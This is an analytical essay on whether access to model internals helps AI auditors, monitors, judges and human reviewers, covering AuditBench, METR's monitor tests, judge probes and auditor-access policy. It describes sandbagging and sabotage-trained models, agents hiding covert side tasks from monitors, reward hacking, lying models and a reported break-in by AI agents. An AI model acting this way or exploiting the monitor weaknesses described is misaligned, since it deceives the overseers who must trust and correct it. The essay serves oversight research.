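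None of the three tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, and results were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. The predictors used what they read, and sometimes a tool revealed something useful, such as an association the target had memorised. But the tools misled the predictors or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel the benefit.

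The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but rarely the connection between them. The two-model verbalizer stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools do better on planted behaviours. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a subject that is absent from the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so it does not stand out in this way.

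Anyone who can query the model could make the edit and see what happens, so their task is a stand-in for harder questions that have no such check. The predictor could not change the target's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies to tools that read activations, not to every use of white-box access. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, says that finding tools that clearly help such agents is an open challenge.

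### Training the target to describe itself

Among methods that need access to the weights, the best AuditBench result came from a tool that leaves the investigator much less to interpret. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. An auditor can attach these weights to a new model built on the same base and ask about its behaviour in plain English. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool.

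These figures are apparently not comparable with the 58.0% for text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the data for their stronger secrecy training, which had taught some models to write the user's replies as well as their own. They retrained those models and repeated all their experiments, but Shenoy and colleagues seem to have used the earlier versions, so it is unclear which of the two methods would now perform better.

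The extra weights can also produce false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tried another version of the weights on the two sandbagging models from the game that Taylor and colleagues ran. With these weights added, 33.0% of answers from those two models contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not sandbag. If these rates held in the release decision, one such claim would raise the probability that a model is bad from 0.10 to about 0.19, just below the 0.2 needed to hold back its release.

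### How far the results apply

AuditBench provides no false alarm rates. Every target has a hidden behaviour, the agent knows there is one to find, and wrong guesses are not penalised as long as one of the ten is right. In the release decision, by contrast, nine models in ten are fine. Probes B and C catch the same share of bad models, but only C is worth adding to the behavioural test, because it raises fewer false alarms. A tool that improves an agent's AuditBench score could resemble either probe.

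A few audits have included harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. Five models are too few to establish an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

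The main AuditBench results also come from a single base model and one small investigator, and the researchers think better prompts and settings could improve them. A more serious problem is that all the behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They used several methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often with every method.

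Four white-box techniques, including activation oracles and steering, gave very different results depending on how the habit was trained into the model. The researchers' most realistic training method mixed the habit into one of the model's original training stages, and it often produced models that were harder to read than the usual ones. Models that learned the habit by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Which training methods produced the hardest models to read also varied by habit and technique, so no simple correction can turn a score on planted behaviours into a forecast for a commercial model.

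*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models trained on medical questions. Measures of a model's realism correlated with how easily auditors could read it, although the study did not establish that realism was the cause. White-box tools may therefore do worse on naturally occurring behaviours than AuditBench suggests. The black-box scores may also be too high, since text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents.

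## Do judges, monitors and people use extra signals when they have them?

The AuditBench investigator had to decide when to call a tool and how to interpret its output, and it often did neither well. Monitors, judges and human reviewers usually have the narrower job of reading a fixed set of evidence and giving a verdict. Some of them gained a great deal from an extra signal, while others gained nothing or did worse.

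### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

In January 2026, METR published a prototype test of AI monitors. An AI agent was given a main task, such as looking up how many votes were cast in an Austrian election. It also had to complete a side task without alerting the monitor, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing a package with a known security flaw. The side tasks stood in for sabotage. The monitor, another language model, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than its main task.

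For each pairing of monitor and agent, METR set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. It then measured how many of the successful side tasks the monitors caught, on average, with and without the agent's reasoning trace:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These figures include a correction from July 2026. METR originally reported a gain of over 50 percentage points for GPT-5, and the summary at the top of its post still gives that figure.

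Because the false alarm rate is fixed, we can convert the catch rates into expected losses. Suppose that one run in ten contains a successful side task and that, as in the release decision, a miss has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Showing the trace then reduces the expected loss from 0.237 to 0.125 for GPT-5, but only from 0.157 to 0.133 for Claude.

METR suggests two reasons for the difference. It had GPT-5's raw traces but only summaries of Claude's, and a summary is a garbling of the trace. Monitors also caught Claude often enough from its actions alone that a trace could add less. The second reason probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the trace also exposed a smaller share of the runs that monitors had missed. In every 100 runs, monitors missed 48 with GPT-5, of which the trace exposed 28, and missed 28 with Claude, of which it exposed only 6. The remaining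 Claude runs may have been harder, though, and METR warns that the two agents' results come from different sets of runs. Separating the two explanations would require raw and summarised traces from the same agent.

This experiment shows that a language model can make good use of an extra signal that is in plain language and directly relevant to the question. Without the reasoning trace, strong monitors tended to miss runs in which the agent did most of the side task in its reasoning and then wrote a short answer in a notes file. The agent's visible actions gave almost no evidence of what it was doing, so the trace added a lot of information. The experiment can't show whether a monitor would benefit from white-box access, because reasoning traces are text that the agent writes, not activations.

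The size of the gain is uncertain. METR had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and it could use only some of the main tasks when reasoning was visible. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's models monitored GPT-5's visible reasoning. Part of the 28-point gain could therefore come from differences in the tasks or monitors. The alarm thresholds were also noisy, because about six innocent runs out of 120 determined each one. METR did not try to get the agents to hide their plans in their reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents that hide them.

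Some transcripts were too long for the weaker monitors to process, mostly because they included reasoning traces. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 23% of its runs for this reason. METR excluded these runs from the catch rates in the table, so the rates show how much a trace helps a monitor that can read all of it.

Other monitors read the evidence and misjudged it. GPT-4o detected that one agent had run a program that searches for security vulnerabilities, but classified this as possibly part of the main task and did not raise an alarm. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this was an elicitation error.

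OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that language-model monitors often performed better with less information about an agent's reasoning and actions.

### What a judge's verdict leaves out

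Developers often use language models as judges to compare other models' answers. These judges can be swayed by an answer's length or by whether it comes first. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one, or has it internally but fails to express it.

Researchers tested 50 judge models with public weights on the hard part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any preference for a position. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained a small probe on each judge's activations, using pairs with known labels, and tested it on other pairs. The probes agreed with the human labels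 84.6% of the time.

Much of this gain could come from answer length, because the shorter answer is usually the better one in these pairs. A classifier that used only length scored 80%, while a smaller probe that read the activations through the logit lens scored 75.8%. To control for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained the larger probe after removing the influence of nine surface features, including length and position. Its score fell to 68.6%, leaving about half of its advantage over guessing. With shuffled labels, it scored 50.7%. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%.

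The gain varied widely across other sets of answer pairs:

| Set of answer pairs | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, hard pairs | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe helped most where answer length predicted the human labels well, and helped little or not at all where it predicted them poorly. It also did not help on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, and so had no second answer to compare for length or position.

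Mukherjee and Sitaram show that information about the preferred answer can be decoded from a judge's activations, and that editing those activations can change its verdict. They leave open whether the judges used that information to reach their verdicts. The probe was trained on human labels to find which activation patterns go with the preferred answer. The judges had no such labels, so the probe's success doesn't show that they knew the right answer and didn't give it. Removing the length bias from the judges' activations did not improve agreement with the human labels, so the bias was not simply hiding a correct verdict.

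With 256 labels, the probe did better than a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. Across six judges and four sets of pairs, the probe averaged 68.2%, the prompt 61.7%, and the plain verdicts 56.8%. Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. A probe trained on other judges' activations raised a new judge's agreement on LLMBar by only 8 percentage points, and slightly lowered it on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. An overseer that wants this signal therefore needs labelled examples for its own judge, on the kind of text the judge will see.

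### People who see how a model works

Well before language models became common, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied how people use this kind of information. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which multiplied features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms by fixed weights and added up the results.

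Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's formula corrected these mistakes less than people who didn't, even though the formula could have helped them see the cause, since it gave each bathroom the same weight however few bedrooms there were. A formula with only two features made it easier for people to anticipate the model's predictions, but it did not lead them to follow the model more closely when those predictions were good.

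The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In a later experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In another, a note on the screen pointing out the unusual apartments was enough to essentially eliminate the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

A language model's fluent explanations can persuade people even when its answers are wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies, two of them from 2025, in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. Some interventions reduced this overreliance but did not make people better at judging when to rely on the system. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes to AI predict better than their demographics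 do whether they will spot its errors, and that people with favourable attitudes rely on it too much.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on reliance as conflicting, since explanations do seem to help people use AI advice more efficiently in some cases. It also suggests that explaining why a model is uncertain could reduce overreliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies in the model's output.

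Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on problems that people would struggle to check for themselves. They showed high school graduates answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw something different alongside the answer. The share of wrong answers accepted, in the third column, follows from the accuracy figures that the researchers published:

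| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". But their figures are more favourable to the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest among people who saw no explanation. With about 200 judgements in each group, however, the differences in this share could be due to chance.

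Whether an explanation helped also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the trace improved people's decisions unless accepting a wrong answer was more than about eight times as bad as rejecting a right one. For the one-sided case, the threshold was about three times as bad. At the 4 to 1 ratio used in the release decision, people would have done better with the trace than with no explanation, but worse with the one-sided case than with none. Only the two-sided case noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers, and it helped most when they thought they could not solve the problem themselves.

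Unlike METR's, this experiment also compared raw and summarised versions of the same model's traces, showing them to different people. People did slightly worse with the summaries, but the difference was small enough to be inconclusive in a sample of this size. Participants rated the traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though the group with the traces tied for the most correct judgements. So asking people which explanation they found useful may be a poor way to choose one.

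### Monitors that read activations

A few monitors already use a model's internals to detect misconduct as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that three capable models with public weights reward hacked in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition is broad and includes copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently.

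The researchers found the signal by comparing average activations on simple artificial examples of code. In ordinary web text, one of the passages that activated it most strongly was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests. The resulting probes caught cases of reward hacking that language models reading the reasoning traces had missed. Running a probe also takes much less compute than having another language model read every transcript, but its value to an overseer depends on how often it flags honest runs.

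Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but according to Lindsey these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that is not reliable enough for that role can still be worth running alongside others, as probe C is when the overseer also has the behavioural test.

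## How can one find out whether more access will help?

An overseer can test whether more access will help by following five steps, using models that someone already knows to be bad or fine. The steps check the premises of the argument for more access, and a failure at each step calls for a different remedy.

### Step 1: Name the decision

The overseer should first write down the decision and work out which readings would change it. In the release decision, the overseer holds back a model once the odds that it is bad exceed 1 to 4. Those odds are 40 to 810 for an unflagged model and 2 to 3 for a flagged one. Suppose a new tool makes its mistakes independently of the test. The overseer will then hold back an unflagged model only if the tool's reading is at least 5.1 times as common in bad models as in fine ones, and will release a flagged model only if the reading is at most 0.375 times as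 common.

Probe B meets neither condition. It fires 2.5 times as often on bad models as on fine ones, and it fails to fire 0.625 times as often on bad models as on fine ones. Probe C passes because it fires 10 times as often on bad models as on fine ones. An overseer who knew both probes' error rates could reject probe B without running it.

Real audits often lack such a definite decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could check, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator in this position could learn a great deal from more access and still have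 no agreement on which findings would stop a release.

### Step 2: Run a control without the internals

An overseer given more access to a model's internals may do better only because it also received more text, computing power or time. To find out whether the internals helped, one can compare it with a control that has the same text and budget but no internals, as Li and colleagues did when they compared their verbalizers with a text-only model.

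Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, made comparisons of this kind on three tasks. They used a small neural network as the auditor and varied its size, how much of the target model it could access, and how many queries it could make.

In a fairness audit, the network had to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. The classifier's outputs already contain that information. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries could reduce it by up to 0.10.

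Access mattered far more when the task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's score was how often a randomly chosen manipulated response looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. With only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the auditor scored about 0.50 however many queries it had. Access to the number behind the prediction and to the network's inner layers raised the average to about 0.69. However, the simulated developer handed over genuine activations for the wrong input, and one that also forged the activations would be harder to catch.

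The remaining task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma with only the question and the reply. Full access raised both scores to about 0.99, so it helped much more on Mistral than on Gemma.

But the control in this last task was weak. It used only a compressed count of the word fragments in each question and reply, and the lies were wrong answers to true-or-false questions. An auditor who could look up the facts would have caught many of them from the reply alone. The control should be the best reader of text available to the overseer.

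### Step 3: Compare the best reader with the actual overseer

When an overseer does no better than the control, the signal may be redundant, nobody may be able to read it, or this overseer may be reading it badly. To find out which, someone has to build the best reader available, such as a trained probe or a team of specialists, and score its decisions on the same models. The gap between the control's score and the best reader's score shows how much the signal can currently contribute. The gap between the best reader's score and the actual overseer's score shows how much of the benefit this overseer fails to get from the signal, and more access won't recover it. For example, an overseer that mistakes probe C for probe B loses the probe's whole benefit as incompatibility cost.

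The best reader must not know the answer in advance. The model that tested AuditBench's tools on their own did know it. The reader's builders should also choose it on one set of models and score it on another. Goyal and colleagues plot the best of 64 runs, selected on the same test data used to score them, which somewhat inflates the scores.

Even if the best available reader finds nothing, a better one might succeed. Planted facts can help show whether the signal is redundant or just hard to read. If a model has learned a fact that the text doesn't reveal, and the best available reader can't find it, the signal is probably hard to read rather than redundant.

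These comparisons need more models than most studies have. Probe C lowers the expected loss by 0.0395, but it changes the decision for only about 6% of models. To show that the gain is more than two standard errors above zero, an overseer would need about 920 models in the usual proportions. If half the models were bad and the overseer reweighted the results, about 310 would be enough. AuditBench and the sandbagging game had far fewer.

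### Step 4: Check the error rates somewhere new

Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on cases where a model's instructions told it to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on the new ones. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they normally gave, the detectors for two models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

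Extra access made some of these failures worse. On lies of that last kind, the detectors tended to do best with the reply and a summary of its word probabilities, and to get worse as the researchers added activations. They often got worse with more training examples too. The researchers suggest this may be because activations let a detector learn details specific to the lies in its training data. A tool that beats its control in one setting can therefore do worse than the control in another.

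Scores like these measure only how well a detector ranks cases. If all of a detector's outputs drift upward, it might still rank lies above honest replies, but an overseer with a fixed threshold would get many more false alarms. The overseer needs to know the hit rate and the false alarm rate at its own threshold, in the new conditions.

Probe C, for example, stops helping once its false alarm rate reaches about 9.9%. If it fires on none of 30 fine models of a new kind, the overseer can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. But even if its false alarm rate were still the documented 5%, it would fire on at least one of the 30 nearly four times in five, so the overseer would usually need to test more than 30 models to rule out a 9.9% rate.

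### Step 5: Compare whole packages at equal cost

Reading internals takes money and time that could go to other tests. Suppose the overseer could spend the price of probe C on more behavioural tests, each with the original test's error rates and with errors independent of the other tests'. Adding one test would reduce the loss from 0.25 to 0.235, and adding two would reduce it to 0.166. The probe would reduce it to 0.2105, so the overseer should buy the probe if it costs as much as one test, and the two tests if it costs as much as both.

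Assuming that the tests make independent mistakes favours the extra tests, since a model that hides its behaviour from one test may hide it from all three. If all three always made the same mistakes, the extra tests would add nothing, and the probe would be the better purchase at either price.

Goyal and colleagues map such trade-offs by training an auditor at every combination of access, queries and network size, then connecting the combinations that perform equally well. In lie detection, the auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less, although Mistral's deeper layers were more useful. An auditor and a reluctant developer might therefore agree on access to a single layer.

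### Choosing a remedy

| Result | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No reading would change the decision | The signal is too weak for this choice | Find another signal |
| The best reader does no better than the control | The signal is redundant | Find a signal that makes different mistakes |
| The best reader misses facts that the model has learned | The signal is too hard to read | Process it better, with probes, helpers or more labelled examples |
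| The best reader gains but the overseer doesn't | The overseer misuses the signal | Retrain the overseer, or give it the reader's verdict |
| The gain disappears in new conditions | The error rates have changed | Measure them again, or drop the tool |
| Other tests gain more for the same money | The tool displaces something better | Drop the tool |

None of these steps measures how developers will respond. The people who made the test models did not train them against the auditor's tool, so the results may not hold once a developer knows which tool the auditor uses.

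The procedure also requires the access it is meant to assess. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers who have every level of access and know the right answers. An auditor negotiating with a company usually has neither, so must argue from results on other models.

### The dispute over auditors' access

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions on how much access auditors should get. Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs to test, so black-box auditors must guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the results. Black-box auditors also can't study a model separately from the filters around it, so they can't tell which one is responsible for a safe answer. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and fine-tune the model, which can bring out dormant abilities. They conclude that audits meant to provide more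 scrutiny need more access.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that an answer to a query is definitely the system's own behaviour, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. Black-box tests also work on systems of any design, cost less and reveal no proprietary code or data. They accept that such tests can't establish a developer's intentions or show whether it follows good practice. Auditors should get further access when a hypothesis test, with its error rates fixed in advance, needs evidence that queries can't provide, but access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

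Both papers accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but they disagree mainly about who has to justify more access. Casper and colleagues base their case on the techniques that access makes possible, but the existence of those techniques doesn't show that auditors who use them reach better verdicts. Cen and Alur's approach requires an estimate of what further evidence would be worth, which often nobody can give before examining it. Later experiments, from a paper Cen co-wrote, support no single rule, since access added little to the fairness audit but was indispensable for catching swapped responses. Charnock and colleagues take a middle position and suggest white-box access for models with a sudden jump in capabilities or when a release depends on the results.

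By late 2026, people were arguing as much about access to companies as about access to weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the break-in by OpenAI's internal models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require it to redact some sensitive findings. The same article reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

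Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had.

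Legislation has so far given auditors little help. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and Goyal and colleagues note that this duty did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies. The European Union's code of practice includes external evaluations. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January that outside access depended on the developer's discretion, and the embedded assessments announced since then also depend on the companies' own commitments.

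### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside assessor recently changed its view because of unpublished evidence, without any access to activations. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some material removed, and gave METR the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only that version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

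The reviewers still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples did not overturn the company's answer on whether the July models were too dangerous to use, but they matter more for deciding whether the same monitoring would be enough for a more capable model.

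Casper and colleagues would class this as outside-the-box access. The examples were about the company's monitoring, which a model's activations don't show, so white-box access to the model would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its checks.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review included a control. METR could have measured what the unpublished evidence contributed by asking a separate team to assess the same questions from the public report alone.

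### Present value and option value

An auditor may want access that has no value yet, because someone may build better tools later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. Suppose probe B is the only probe currently available for a model's internals and adds no value to the behavioural test, but there is a 30% chance that someone will build probe C in time to affect the decision. The option is then worth 0.3 × 0.0395, or about 0.012 per model, before subtracting any costs.

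A later reading has option value only if it can still change something. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Access must also be harder to get later than now, because an auditor who could get it on the day that probe C appeared would gain nothing from having it earlier.

A developer may be able to keep open the option of more access later without giving auditors full access today. It could preserve each model's weights and logs, and agree to let auditors run approved tools on them in the future. The weights would stay on the developer's computers, and auditors would not have to take time away from their current tests.

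Some people need access sooner, because nobody can build or calibrate a better probe without models to practise on. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that access to internals will become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box methods. Researchers could prepare for that by working on internals now, even if auditors still base their verdicts on tests with known error rates.
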